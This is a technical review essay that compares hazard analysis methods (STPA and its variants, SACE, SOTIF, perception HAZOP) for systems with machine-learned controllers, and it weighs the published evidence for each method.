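In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) sorts scenarios by where the control loop fails, which helps identify what STPA loses when the controller is learned. The controller may receive bad information, a good command may not reach the machine intact, or the machine may respond badly to a command that does. Analysts can study these scenarios without understanding the controller's reasoning. In the remaining class, the controller receives correct information and still gives an unsafe command. Here Thomas tells analysts to ask, "Why would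 <controller> make this decision?" He suggests examining the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of its inputs, current mode and any other inputs that might conflict.

For hand-written software, an engineer can look these up. Suppose the team gives the trained policy a crosswind sensor, and it still aborts in light wind with almost no fuel. The simulator may seldom have run the aircraft low on fuel, the reward may have punished a rough landing more heavily than running out of fuel, or the policy may still depend on sideslip and make little use of the new sensor. More than one of these guesses could be right, but reading the weights will not show which.

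Analysts have used STPA on pilots for years, even though they can't inspect a pilot's mind any more than a network's reasoning. But they have other ways to learn about people. They can question a pilot, read the training manual, and draw on decades of research into typical mistakes, such as losing track of which mode an autopilot is in. Leveson and Thomas also recommend involving a human-factors expert. A network's mistakes need not resemble a person's. For example, a detector that reliably finds pedestrians may miss one wheeling a bicycle, whom a person would recognise.

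Learned software also differs from the software that STPA's developers usually have in mind. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* attributes most software-related losses to requirements errors, in which the program does exactly what its developers intended but what they intended is unsafe. STPA suits that problem because it produces better requirements. But engineers who train a network can have the right requirement and still not get the behaviour it calls for, because they can only train the network towards it.

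*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with practitioners about using STPA and the older FMEA on machine-learning products. Participants liked starting from losses and liked the four types of unsafe control action, but they found it hard to draw a control structure for a machine-learning model and to decide where the system's boundary should lie. The interviews left too little time for adequate feedback on causal scenarios, the step where a learned controller causes the most difficulty.

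Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, are more optimistic. They asked whether traits such as opacity force major changes to STPA, and applied it to three systems in medicine and creative work. One used linear regression to warn of sepsis in premature babies, one used reinforcement learning, and one generated images from text. They concluded that the steps "readily apply" with a few adaptations, and wrote a guide for people with no training in system safety. Four people tried an early draft of the guide. The sepsis model is a weak test of opacity, because a linear regression is a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read. The other two systems are better tests, but the main aim was to trace harms through the teams, users and companies around a model, and an analyst can do much of that without explaining any single output.

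### Constraining the network from outside

One response is to stop asking why the controller acts as it does. When Bowers and Thomas applied STPA before the flight test of a neural-network-controlled aircraft, they assumed that the network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the limits on it and the people around it could handle whatever it did.

An analyst could treat the driverless taxi the same way, by assuming that its network may command any amount of braking, or none, at any moment. The analyst then doesn't need to know what the network has registered, and can instead analyze whatever stands between the network and the brakes. This can be a short program with readable variables and rules, which is the kind of controller STPA was designed for.

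*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies STPA to "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a separate run-time safety system bounds a neural-network controller. The study derives requirements before development begins. One reason for bounding the network is that verifying an autonomous controller by conventional testing might take hundreds of billions of hours.

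*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) generalizes the approach. Designers assign at least one controller, which may be an automatic safeguard or a human supervisor, to each safety constraint they choose to address. The analyst then repeats STPA on the enlarged system because safeguards introduce hazards of their own. For example, a check on a model's outputs can suppress a correct answer.

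A safeguard can only enforce limits on things it can detect. Speed and altitude are easy to detect. In the taxi, a program connected to a laser scanner could brake for any solid object within 17 metres, and it would stop for the person with the bicycle without having to classify anything. It might also brake hard for a plastic bag when another car is close behind. To tell the bag from a child, the safeguard would need the kind of recognition the engineers used a network to provide. Outside constraints therefore suit hazards that simple sensors can detect, and are much weaker where safety depends on recognising what something is.

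Researchers have recently begun to use STPA on general-purpose AI models, where the loss may be people's control over the system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends the method because it can find risks that are not obvious. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes the hazard of safeguards that do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint is that the system must detect a mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Assuming that the model could do anything is less helpful here, because safeguards against every conceivable output would leave little worth deploying. Engineers must therefore estimate what the model can do, and if they underestimate it, the constraint would fail.

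### Taking the analysis into training

The alternative is to look for the reason in how the network was developed. Before proposing a method for this, Qi and colleagues surveyed earlier work. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with learning-enabled systems, machine learning, or robotics and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. They removed those that mentioned STPA only in passing, leaving 59, and then removed duplicates and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning, leaving 31, all published between 2015 and 2023.

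According to their table, 17 of the 31 modified the method and 14 used it unchanged. Only two, both about autonomous vehicles, modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

The 17 papers that modified STPA are poor evidence that learned components require a different method. Many of the changes added security or privacy to the analysis, or combined STPA with another technique such as fault trees. One paper used ChatGPT to help with the analysis. The survey's selection was also broad, since it includes a study of an automatic crane trolley and one of a software tool for safety engineering, neither of which mentions learning in its title. The survey does support the narrower finding that hardly anyone had extended STPA to cover training. It does not show whether the 14 papers that used ordinary STPA missed hazards as a result.

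Qi and colleagues' method, DeepSTPA, keeps STPA's usual steps but adds two kinds of control loop. They demonstrate it on an automatic emergency braking system that uses a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each available action. The system normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

The first addition covers development, from preparing the training environment through training and evaluation to deployment. It treats developers as controllers and their design choices as control actions. One unsafe control action is "incomplete reward function design", in which a developer neglects a secondary goal. Suppose the reward penalises hitting anything ahead but not needless hard braking. The network could then learn to brake at shadows, and cars behind could run into the car. An analyst who modelled only the car on the road could record the needless braking, but the diagram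 would leave out the developer who wrote the reward.

The second addition divides the network into layers. A convolutional layer moves a small window across the picture and extracts features from what falls inside it. If the window is too large or moves too far at each step, the layer extracts too little information and might miss a small, distant pedestrian. Another entry covers the end of the network, where the estimated reward for an action can differ from the true reward, causing the system to choose the wrong action.

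The development loops seem more useful than the layers. A team can ask who reviews the reward function and what that person might leave out, and act on the answer. The layer entries read more like a list of known problems in machine learning. The causes given for the wrong reward estimate include poor generalisation and the need for too many training samples. The proposed requirements include more varied data and a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, which would be sensible advice for almost any network trained this way. Some entries also use STPA's terms loosely. An unsafe control action should include the context in which a command is dangerous, but the size of a window is fixed by the design and has no such context. It is a possible cause of an unsafe control action, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to confuse the two.

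Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with plain STPA on six attributes, using their own ratings, with no independent analysts and no count of hazards behind them. They rated plain STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but rated DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and difficult. The plain STPA results came from another team's earlier analysis of an emergency braking system, while DeepSTPA was applied to a particular trained agent. Qi and colleagues reason that a diagram with more control actions will yield more unsafe ones, which is true but doesn't show whether the extra entries matter. Their conclusion that DeepSTPA is more effective is therefore an opinion, though a plausible one for the development loops.

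### RL-STPA

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, published in April 2026, accept that the analyst cannot read the policy, and replace much of the reasoning about causes with experiments. They keep the names of STPA's steps but change most of the contents:

| Step | Ordinary STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define losses, hazards and constraints | The same |
| Control structure | Draw controllers, commands and feedback | Divide the mission into subtasks, mostly by phase |
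| Unsafe control actions | Consider each command in context | Run the trained agent on each subtask and look for actions that are missing, mistimed, too weak, too strong or out of place |
| Loss scenarios | Work back through decision rules, beliefs and feedback | Add wind, sensor noise, delays and other disturbances, and see which go with failure |
| Requirements | Constrain the controllers | Limit the conditions of use, and change the reward or the training |

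After changing the training, the team repeats the process until the agent meets the safety criteria. The team evaluates the policy in parts but still trains it as a whole, on the grounds that dividing the training would lose behaviour that emerges from the complete task.

The demonstration uses a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and coming closer is one of the listed hazards. The researchers trained the agent for 20 million time steps and divided its mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs in each condition. With a single tree in the way and no wind, the drone succeeded every time. With a cluster of three trees, it succeeded in 90% of runs. Wind made a larger difference:

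| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from the flight paths that the drone was mostly reacting with the wrong strength. They attributed this to training with too little disturbance and proposed adding wind in stages. This explains the drone's behavior by the policy's training history but leaves the policy's reasoning unexplained. Engineers can test the explanation, because the agent should do better after the extra training if it is right. The researchers added the wind stages but left the results, the most informative part of the experiment, for future work.

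The researchers judge the original agent too favourably. They call it safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Yet even with one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree. The researchers counted those runs as successes because no loss followed, but by the definitions they adopt from STPA, a hazard had occurred and the agent had broken a constraint. They responded by adding a penalty for flying too close, which is hard to reconcile with calling the earlier version safe. Twenty runs is also a small sample. At 95% confidence, an agent that succeeds in all 20 could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%. At 4.5 metres per second, where the agent failed once, the rate could be up to about 22%.

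It is also unclear how much STPA contributed. A developer unfamiliar with the method might well test a drone in wind, and the demonstration includes no ordinary evaluation for comparison. The STPA steps did, however, identify breaching the separation limit as a hazard in its own right. From this, a reader can tell that the apparently perfect runs were not safe, although the researchers did not draw this conclusion.

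### Too many contexts to list

Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that analysts cannot list every unsafe control action, because the number of possible system states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 contexts and twenty give more than a million, and these totals must then be multiplied by the number of commands and the four ways each can be unsafe. The objection applies to ordinary software, but learning makes it more serious. Harel adds that AI components may change their behaviour in use, which would make even a complete list go out of date.

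The number of experiments needed grows in the same way. Senczyszyn and colleagues name eight kinds of disturbance, including fog, blocked sensors and sluggish motors. Testing every combination of these at five levels each, with 20 runs per combination, would take 7.8 million simulated flights. They propose concentrating the tests on critical regions, but acknowledge that this may miss rare cases.

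STPA's developers argue, convincingly for conventional systems, that nobody should try to list everything. Leveson and Thomas work backwards from a few hazards, which they claim leaves orders of magnitude fewer possibilities than going through all the flaws a system might have. Thomas begins with a small number of broad scenarios and adds detail only where the team has not found a solution. A single constraint can also cover a huge number of contexts. For example, "The computer must not brake during a normal takeoff" applies to every runway, load and type of weather.

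STPA's constraints can also apply to a learned controller, since they describe what it must do and not how it decides. Checking that the controller obeys them is harder. An engineer can see which variables a hand-written rule uses. If the rule for aborting a landing depends only on estimated crosswind, the colour of the runway cannot affect it, and nobody has to test different colours. If a learned policy uses camera images, the colour might affect its decision, as might the angle of the sun or a pattern on somebody's coat. The list of constraints can stay short, but the analyst can no longer rule out most of the circumstances in which the controller might break them by looking at which variables it uses.

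Harel proposes moving part of the work from design to operation. Engineers would define a limited number of operating scenarios, and the system would continually check that all its parts were working to the same one. If the situation matched none of them, the system would switch to a conservative mode. His example is a 2001 incident at Kandahar in Afghanistan, in which a battery change reset a GPS unit and replaced the target coordinates with the unit's own position. A check that the device's mode fitted the task could have caught this, because software could represent both explicitly. The driverless taxi is harder to protect this way because, if its detector misses a pedestrian, the rest of the system receives a description of an empty road, which matches a very common scenario.

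## Methods written for autonomous systems

Safety researchers have written several newer methods for systems that, like the driverless taxi, may act on a false description of their surroundings. In SACE, from the University of York, analysts compare the real surroundings with what the system has detected and work out where each decision would lead. The car industry's SOTIF standard covers functions that work as built but are inadequate for the situation. A second York method adapts HAZOP to perception systems trained by machine learning. Engineers use all three alongside conventional safety work.

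### SACE starts from the surroundings

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages of work that lead to a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. York first published the guidance in 2022. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification.

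Hawkins and colleagues want analysts to describe an autonomous system's surroundings more systematically than they would for a conventional machine, because no operator is there to cope with unusual conditions. In the first stage, engineers define the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work autonomously. If the domain of an office robot includes "doors" but not what they are made of, the analysts may overlook a translucent door that a laser scanner can't detect. The domain of a shuttle bus that drives among pedestrians needs separate entries for children and adults. But each distinction multiplies the combinations to consider, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail can make the analysis intractable.

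The engineers also write operating scenarios, which are sequences of events within the domain, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner from different corridors. The second stage is the hazard analysis:

1. Analysts break each scenario into steps and mark where the system interacts with its surroundings. This includes encounters that have nothing to do with the task, such as a visitor crossing a delivery robot's route.
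2. They find the decision points, where the system must choose what to do, and list its options at each one.
3. They combine every option with the real state of the surroundings and with the "belief state", which is what the system has registered about them.
4. They work out the outcome of each combination and how severe it could be.
5. They write each dangerous combination as a hazardous scenario, which names what the system is doing, the state of the surroundings and the decision.
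6. A qualified person who was not involved reviews the results, or the team checks them by further analysis, such as simulation.

Analysts have to separate decisions from the understanding that comes before them. Detecting an object is understanding, and choosing whether to slow down is a decision. An automatic insulin pump could correctly register that a patient's blood sugar is rising and still leave the infusion rate unchanged. A better sensor would not prevent that mistake, because its reading was already correct.

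### A robot meets an object in its path

One of the guidance's examples is a robot following a planned path through a building. The relevant feature is whether there is an object in the way, and the robot has four options. Hawkins and colleagues work through nine of the sixteen combinations, and the same reasoning fills in the other seven:

| Option | Object present and registered | Object present, not registered | No object, but one registered | No object, none registered |
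|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| Continue more slowly | Milder collision | Milder collision | Delay | Delay |
| Change path to keep a safe distance | Safe | Not possible | Safe if the new path is clear | Not possible |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction |

In the most obvious hazardous scenario, an object is in the robot's path and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The analysts then consider what could make the outcome worse. A collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could lengthen the robot's stopping distance.

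Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's belief state out of the hazardous scenario and treat it as a possible cause, because driving into an object has the same result whether or not the robot has registered it. Knowing the belief state helps engineers choose the remedy. They need to improve the robot's perception if it didn't register the object, or change how it decides if it did and drove on anyway.

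Two kinds of entry are more doubtful. Changing path is "safe" partly because the guidance describes the option as changing path to keep a safe separation. The list does not include a turn that brings the robot too close to somebody else. The "not possible" entry is based on the assumption that a robot has no reason to go round an object it hasn't registered. Yet the robot can apparently stop without registering anything, and a learned controller could also swerve because of a reflection on the floor. Analysts of a trained system should probably fill in these entries rather than exclude them.

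### Sixteen rows, or four thousand

For one yes/no feature, there are two real states, two belief states and four options, so the table has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows. Each further feature multiplies the total by four. If the analysts also consider whether the floor is wet, whether there is a blind corner ahead, whether somebody is walking behind the robot and whether somebody is beside it, there are five features and 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 rows. At a minute per row, analysing one decision would take about 68 hours. Ten features would give more than four million rows.

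Analysts can shorten the work by leaving out the belief state at first. Five two-valued features and four options then give 2⁵ × 4 = 128 combinations of real state and option, which a team could review in an afternoon. They need to consider beliefs only for the hazardous combinations, to find out why the robot might choose that option.

Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, describe an earlier form of the table. They had considered a version of HAZOP for robots that works from software design diagrams, but found it exhaustive and unfocused, with a number of states that would quickly become too large. Their own table also grows quickly. For an office robot and just two features, a blind corner and a static object, there are 64 combinations, of which they print 14. To limit the table, they include only features that are relevant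 to the decision. When a shuttle bus is about to enter a roundabout, a cyclist coming from the right is relevant, and a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind is not. This is sensible, but the analyst has to judge relevance before seeing the outcomes, and a cyclist 20 metres behind could matter a great deal if the shuttle braked hard.

Even a full table covers only the features and options that somebody put into it. If nobody lists translucent doors, the table has no row for them. Yes/no features also leave out distance and speed, which often determine whether a decision is safe. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in a complex setting such as a city street. They still tell the reviewer to check that the team has identified all the hazardous scenarios, which is impossible without a complete list.

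Engineers met this problem even in a simple setting. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) analysed a robot that would cut, clean and pack radioactive samples inside a glovebox, a sealed container for handling them. The analysis produced so many outcomes that the team used severity ratings to pick out those that could injure someone. The team found no guidance in SACE on how to check that it had considered all the relevant environmental conditions, so it relied on peer review. A glovebox has controlled pressure, humidity and lighting, and few ways to hurt anyone, so peer reviewers would have far more to consider for a robot that works on a street.

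### The same decision in STPA

An STPA analyst would consider the robot's commands one at a time, using the four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | "Stop" | "Change path" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The robot doesn't stop for a person in its path when there is no room to go round | The robot keeps heading for an object it has no distance left to stop for |
| Given | The robot stops in front of a fire exit, or just ahead of somebody walking behind it | The robot turns into a person beside it |
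| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts to stop with less distance left than it needs | The robot turns before it has checked the space beside it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The robot moves off while the person is still crossing | The robot keeps turning and hits the wall |

Both analyses identify the main hazards, which are driving into something and blocking the way. STPA also covers timing and duration. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.1 metres to stop. If it gives the brake command 1 metre from an object, it hits the object at 0.5 metres per second. In SACE's decision table, this robot has chosen "stop and wait", and the only danger listed for that option is obstruction. Nothing in the table would prompt an analyst to consider stopping too late, but the analyst could add it as a fifth option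 or find it in the sixth stage, where the team applies HAZOP's guide words to the design.

SACE handles the robot's surroundings better than STPA does. Its analysts go through the features of a written operating domain one by one, while an STPA analyst has to think of the contexts in which "stop" would be dangerous. An analyst whose list includes wet floors and translucent doors is more likely to remember both. SACE analysts also routinely consider the case where the robot detects an object that isn't there, because their table has a column for it. STPA analysts usually reach this case at the last step, when they ask why the robot stopped unnecessarily.

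The belief state in SACE is similar to the process model in STPA, because a mismatch between either one and reality explains many unsafe decisions. SACE assumes that a system senses, understands, decides and acts, and that an analyst can tell these apart. In a learned controller, the analyst may be unable to identify either a belief state or a process model. The analyst can still use the 128 combinations of real state and option, because both can be checked from outside the system.

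The methods also differ in who appears in the analysis. STPA starts from the control structure, so the analyst includes the people who load the robot, plan its routes and maintain it. SACE starts from the operating domain and the robot's decisions, so these people appear mainly as things the robot might meet. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, criticise safety work on autonomous systems in general for concentrating on technical measures such as overall performance. Their example is an autonomous ship, where hazards can come from poor interactions with the port, maintenance and navigation services it depends on. An analyst who examined only the ship's decisions could miss those hazards.

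### SOTIF: when nothing has failed

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The older ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts, while SOTIF covers hazards from a functional insufficiency, meaning that the specification has a gap or the function does not perform well enough. A triggering condition is something in the situation that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In the braking example, the insufficiency is a network trained on too few pictures of people wheeling bicycles in the dark. Every car with that network has the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is somebody wheeling a bicycle across an unlit road.

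The standard also covers misuse that designers could foresee. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, mention a Peugeot that left a motorway while its driver sat in the back seat. He had used a water bottle to imitate the pull of a hand on the steering wheel.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the problems of cameras, radar and laser scanners by origin. They assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and interference from the environment, such as fog, to SOTIF. They add a category for combinations of problems, which often fall under both standards. For instance, a slightly misaligned camera might work well enough in dry weather, and a correctly aligned one in rain, but a misaligned camera in rain might miss a pedestrian. Two teams that each analysed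 only the problems under one standard could both overlook this.

SOTIF divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Developers make known unsafe scenarios safe by improving the design or restricting the conditions of use. They also search for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests, and deal with any they find in the same way. The aim is to make both unsafe groups small enough to accept.

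Engineers can estimate how often a system will encounter kinds of scenarios they have not yet seen. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 encounters, and 20 of them are of kinds that occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the share of future encounters that will be of a new kind at about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. This gives a team some idea of whether to keep searching for new scenarios, but it does not show which new kinds will be dangerous. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles the test driving, and it changes with how finely the engineers sort the encounters.

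SOTIF differs most clearly from HARA in what engineers must do after they find a hazard. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, both analyses identified the wrongly accepted road as a hazard and gave it the same severity and controllability, but the HARA still rated it QM. SOTIF requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, however rare the situation, so the engineers could not set this one aside.

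They then have to turn the hazard into numerical requirements that a network can meet. Abbaspour and colleagues give illustrative requirements for the part of the perception system that checks whether the car is on a suitable road. It must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. At five updates a second, with one classification per update, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, whereas allowing only one error requires an accuracy of about 99.9994%. The two requirements could agree only if all 1,800 errors came in one unbroken run, lasting six minutes, and that run counted as a single false classification. A developer who tested only for 99% accuracy could pass a network that makes 1,800 times as many errors as the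 stricter requirement allows.

### HAZOP for trained perception

Molloy and McDermid, both at York, wanted a way to determine how a perception system could contribute to hazards that engineers have already identified for the whole vehicle. They think STPA has merit for the vehicle as a whole, but chose HAZOP for perception because HAZOP follows flows, and perception is a flow of information from sensors to decisions. They look for what they call a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality.

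They reinterpreted HAZOP's standard guide words for this purpose and added "intermittent". Most of the examples come from real systems:

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No, part of | Something relevant is missing | A pedestrian half hidden behind another at a crossing |
| Less | Several things are missing | Pedestrians partly behind trees |
| As well as | The system reports something that isn't there | A cloud formation appears as a crossing truck |
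| More | The system reports several things that aren't there | Joins in the concrete appear as taxiway lines |
| Other than | The class is wrong | The moon appears as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | A direction is wrong | A pedestrian walking towards the car appears to walk away |
| Early | The report comes sooner than necessary | The car brakes for something still far off |
| Late | The report comes too late for a safe response | The car recognises a pedestrian about a second before impact |
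| Intermittent | An object comes and goes, or its class keeps changing | A person is a vehicle in one picture and an unknown object in the next |

Some of the guide words overlap, and Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience might reduce several of them to false positives and false negatives. They also stress that a deviation need not be hazardous. If a detector misses one pedestrian behind another, the car may stop for the one in front and hit neither. An intermittent classification might also be harmless, unless the software discards an object's past movements whenever its class changes, which leaves the car unable to predict where the object is going. An analyst using the guide words still has to know such design details to recognise the danger.

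Molloy and McDermid demonstrate the method on a lane-keeping car. They divide the feature into capabilities, such as automatic lane centring, and then into the information each needs, such as the position of lane markings and the curvature of the road ahead. Applying "less" to the curvature describes a car that perceives a bend as gentler than it is and enters it too fast. The sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, where v is the speed and r the radius. At 30 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 300 metres produces 3 metres per second squared, the normal limit in the UN steering regulation they use. If the true radius is 200 metres, the acceleration is 4.5. An engineer can use the limit to calculate the largest curvature error the perception system may make at each speed, which gives a testable requirement.

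The columns for causes are less informative. For almost every deviation, they list some of the same few causes: a malfunctioning camera, incorrect interpretation of the camera's data, a value out of range, conditions that obscure the view, or a conflict with other data. For a learned system, "incorrect interpretation" covers most of what an analyst would want explained. Qi and colleagues had the same problem with HILLS when they reached the network's inner layers.

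Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would catch such problems anyway, and reply that these malfunctions are occurring in cars already on the road. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it is weaker evidence for this particular method, because they chose the guide words with reported malfunctions in mind and the words were bound to fit them. Malfunctions discovered after the guide words were chosen would be a better test.

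The analysis covers one type of sensor at a time, although real cars combine several. Molloy and McDermid leave common failures across sensors for later work, and acknowledge concerns about the size of a full industrial analysis. They suggest that manufacturers could share a standard analysis of common features and extend it for new designs, as aircraft makers do with lists of known hazards. When they wrote the paper, they had begun trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building.

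### AMLAS, UL 4600 and the older methods

SACE stops at requirements for subsystems. For a component that uses machine learning, Hawkins and colleagues refer engineers to AMLAS, York's guidance on the assurance of machine learning for autonomous systems. AMLAS has six phases: defining the component's role, deriving its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it with separate data, and checking that it still behaves properly on the real hardware. Engineers use AMLAS to argue that a component meets its safety requirements, but they need to identify the vehicle's hazards first. The perception analysis is meant to supply requirements for use in AMLAS.

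UL 4600, from the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It centres on a safety case, in which developers set out why their product is acceptably safe. The standard contains long lists of topics that this argument should address, but it does not prescribe one method of hazard analysis. An assessor can use the lists to spot a neglected topic, such as how a vehicle behaves around emergency crews, but the developers still have to find the specific hazards.

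In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must add methods for decisions and perception, especially learned perception. Principles such as searching for single points of failure apply to a driverless taxi as much as to an aircraft. But a machine now fills in details that people used to supply from their general understanding of the world. McDermid and colleagues contrast cars with the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose trains have run autonomously for decades with a good safety record. Fences keep people off its tracks and signals control its traffic. Osborne and colleagues likewise think that classical techniques are adequate for automated railways, but that complicated surroundings call for other techniques.

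SACE's design fits this position. Hawkins and colleagues assume that a conventional safety process, which they do not describe, is running alongside theirs. SACE is therefore meant to supplement a company's older methods rather than replace them, and an engineer who used it alone would miss ordinary hazards such as a leaking brake line. In the sixth stage, they look for hazardous failures with HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees, adding guide words such as "erroneous but credible" for false information that looks plausible.

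The position is easier to defend for some parts of the older methods than for others. FMEA can handle a broken lens on a driverless taxi exactly as it does on an ordinary car. But a fault tree for the taxi needs evidence about shared gaps in training data, and a HAZOP team needs a statement of what the detector should report. Engineers can't treat these additions as optional, because the older methods give poor answers without them.

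Hawkins and colleagues are fairly open about what SACE leaves out. It covers work done before deployment, so it would not tell the taxi's manufacturer how to reassess a retrained detector that is already on the road. It also covers only a single autonomous system. Analysts include other autonomous systems as part of the surroundings, but the guidance does not deal with the further safety problems of several systems working together, such as the line of ten cars that each brake a little harder than the one in front. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". They report that the UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for driverless cars, such as being as safe as a competent and careful driver, and that none won a majority.

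McDermid and colleagues add that York's methods do not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs, and that engineers have more experience with AMLAS than with SACE. Researchers who did not develop AMLAS have used it for a pedestrian emergency braking system. This shows that outsiders can follow the guidance, but not that it helped them find more problems.

### Whether they find more hazards

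No independent study appears to have tested whether SACE or the York perception analysis finds more hazards than an older method on the same system. Most of the published examples come from the methods' developers and are meant to explain how the steps work.

Mulvana and colleagues come closest to an outside trial of SACE. Most of them worked on nuclear robotics, but two, Hawkins and Osborne, had helped to write SACE. The team applied it to a glovebox with real hardware and a notional AI controller, and had completed only the first two stages. They conclude that traditional analysis does not fully examine the consequences of an autonomous system's decisions, and that SACE's decision analysis does so comprehensively. They describe that analysis as similar to a HAZOP but don't report a HAZOP of the same decisions for comparison, so their claim that SACE finds what older methods miss remains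 untested. Their experience is good evidence of the effort SACE requires, and their complaint about missing guidance is more credible because Hawkins and Osborne co-wrote the paper.

A fair comparison would have to separate the decision table from the description of the operating domain that comes before it. Suppose one team used SACE on the office robot and another used HAZOP without a list of the robot's surroundings. The SACE team might well find the translucent door first because its list mentioned what doors are made of. If the HAZOP team had the same list and found the same hazards, most of the benefit would come from describing the surroundings carefully, and engineers could get it without changing their hazard analysis method. If the SACE team still found more hazards, particularly cases in which the robot had registered something false, that would be good evidence that the table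 itself helps.

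## Controlled experiments and side-by-side comparisons

Few researchers have applied different hazard analysis methods to the same system and compared the results. The best-designed of these experiments favours STPA over fault trees and FMEA, while a case study on a car's collision-avoidance system found little difference between STPA and FMEA. Neither study involved a learned controller, and both results depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

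### Twenty-one students and three systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 engineering students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each time on a different system:

| System | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door control | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
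| Anti-lock brakes | FMEA | Fault trees | STPA |
| Aircraft collision warning | Fault trees | STPA | FMEA |

This layout is good because an unusually able group would raise the scores of all three methods, and no group could benefit from having analysed the same system before. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software. At the end of each session, the group merged its members' lists into one report.

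Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured "recall", which they defined as the requirements found with one method divided by those found with all three. They also measured coverage, the share of different types of requirement found, such as those dealing with missing inputs or wrong outputs. The averages were:

| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Coverage | 40% | 63% | 70% |
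| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

A difference counted as statistically significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the methods were equally good, was below 0.05. Effectiveness differed significantly between every pair of methods (p = 0.001 for STPA against fault trees, 0.021 for STPA against FMEA, and 0.044 for FMEA against fault trees). STPA also took significantly longer than fault trees (p = 0.002) and FMEA (p = 0.006). In a questionnaire, the students rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003), but their ratings of how easy the methods were to understand or use did not differ significantly.

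Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA less efficient, judging only by how many minutes each analysis took. Dividing average recall by average time gives about 23% of the requirements per hour for STPA, 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees, so the STPA groups found requirements at least as fast. They also used nearly all of their 120 minutes and might have found more with a longer session.

The data are weaker than the significance tests suggest. Seven students wrote each report, so the effectiveness results rest on nine reports, three per method. The averages and spreads for coverage fit fault tree groups covering 3, 3 and 6 of the ten types, and STPA groups covering 6, 7 and 8. One fault tree group therefore did as well as the weakest STPA group. The list of types came partly from a book by Leveson, STPA's developer, which may have favoured STPA.

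The recall figures also add up to exactly 100%. If groups using different methods had found the same requirement, and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the sum would exceed 100%. So either no two methods led students to the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, the figures show that the STPA groups wrote longer lists, but not that the other groups missed the requirements on those lists.

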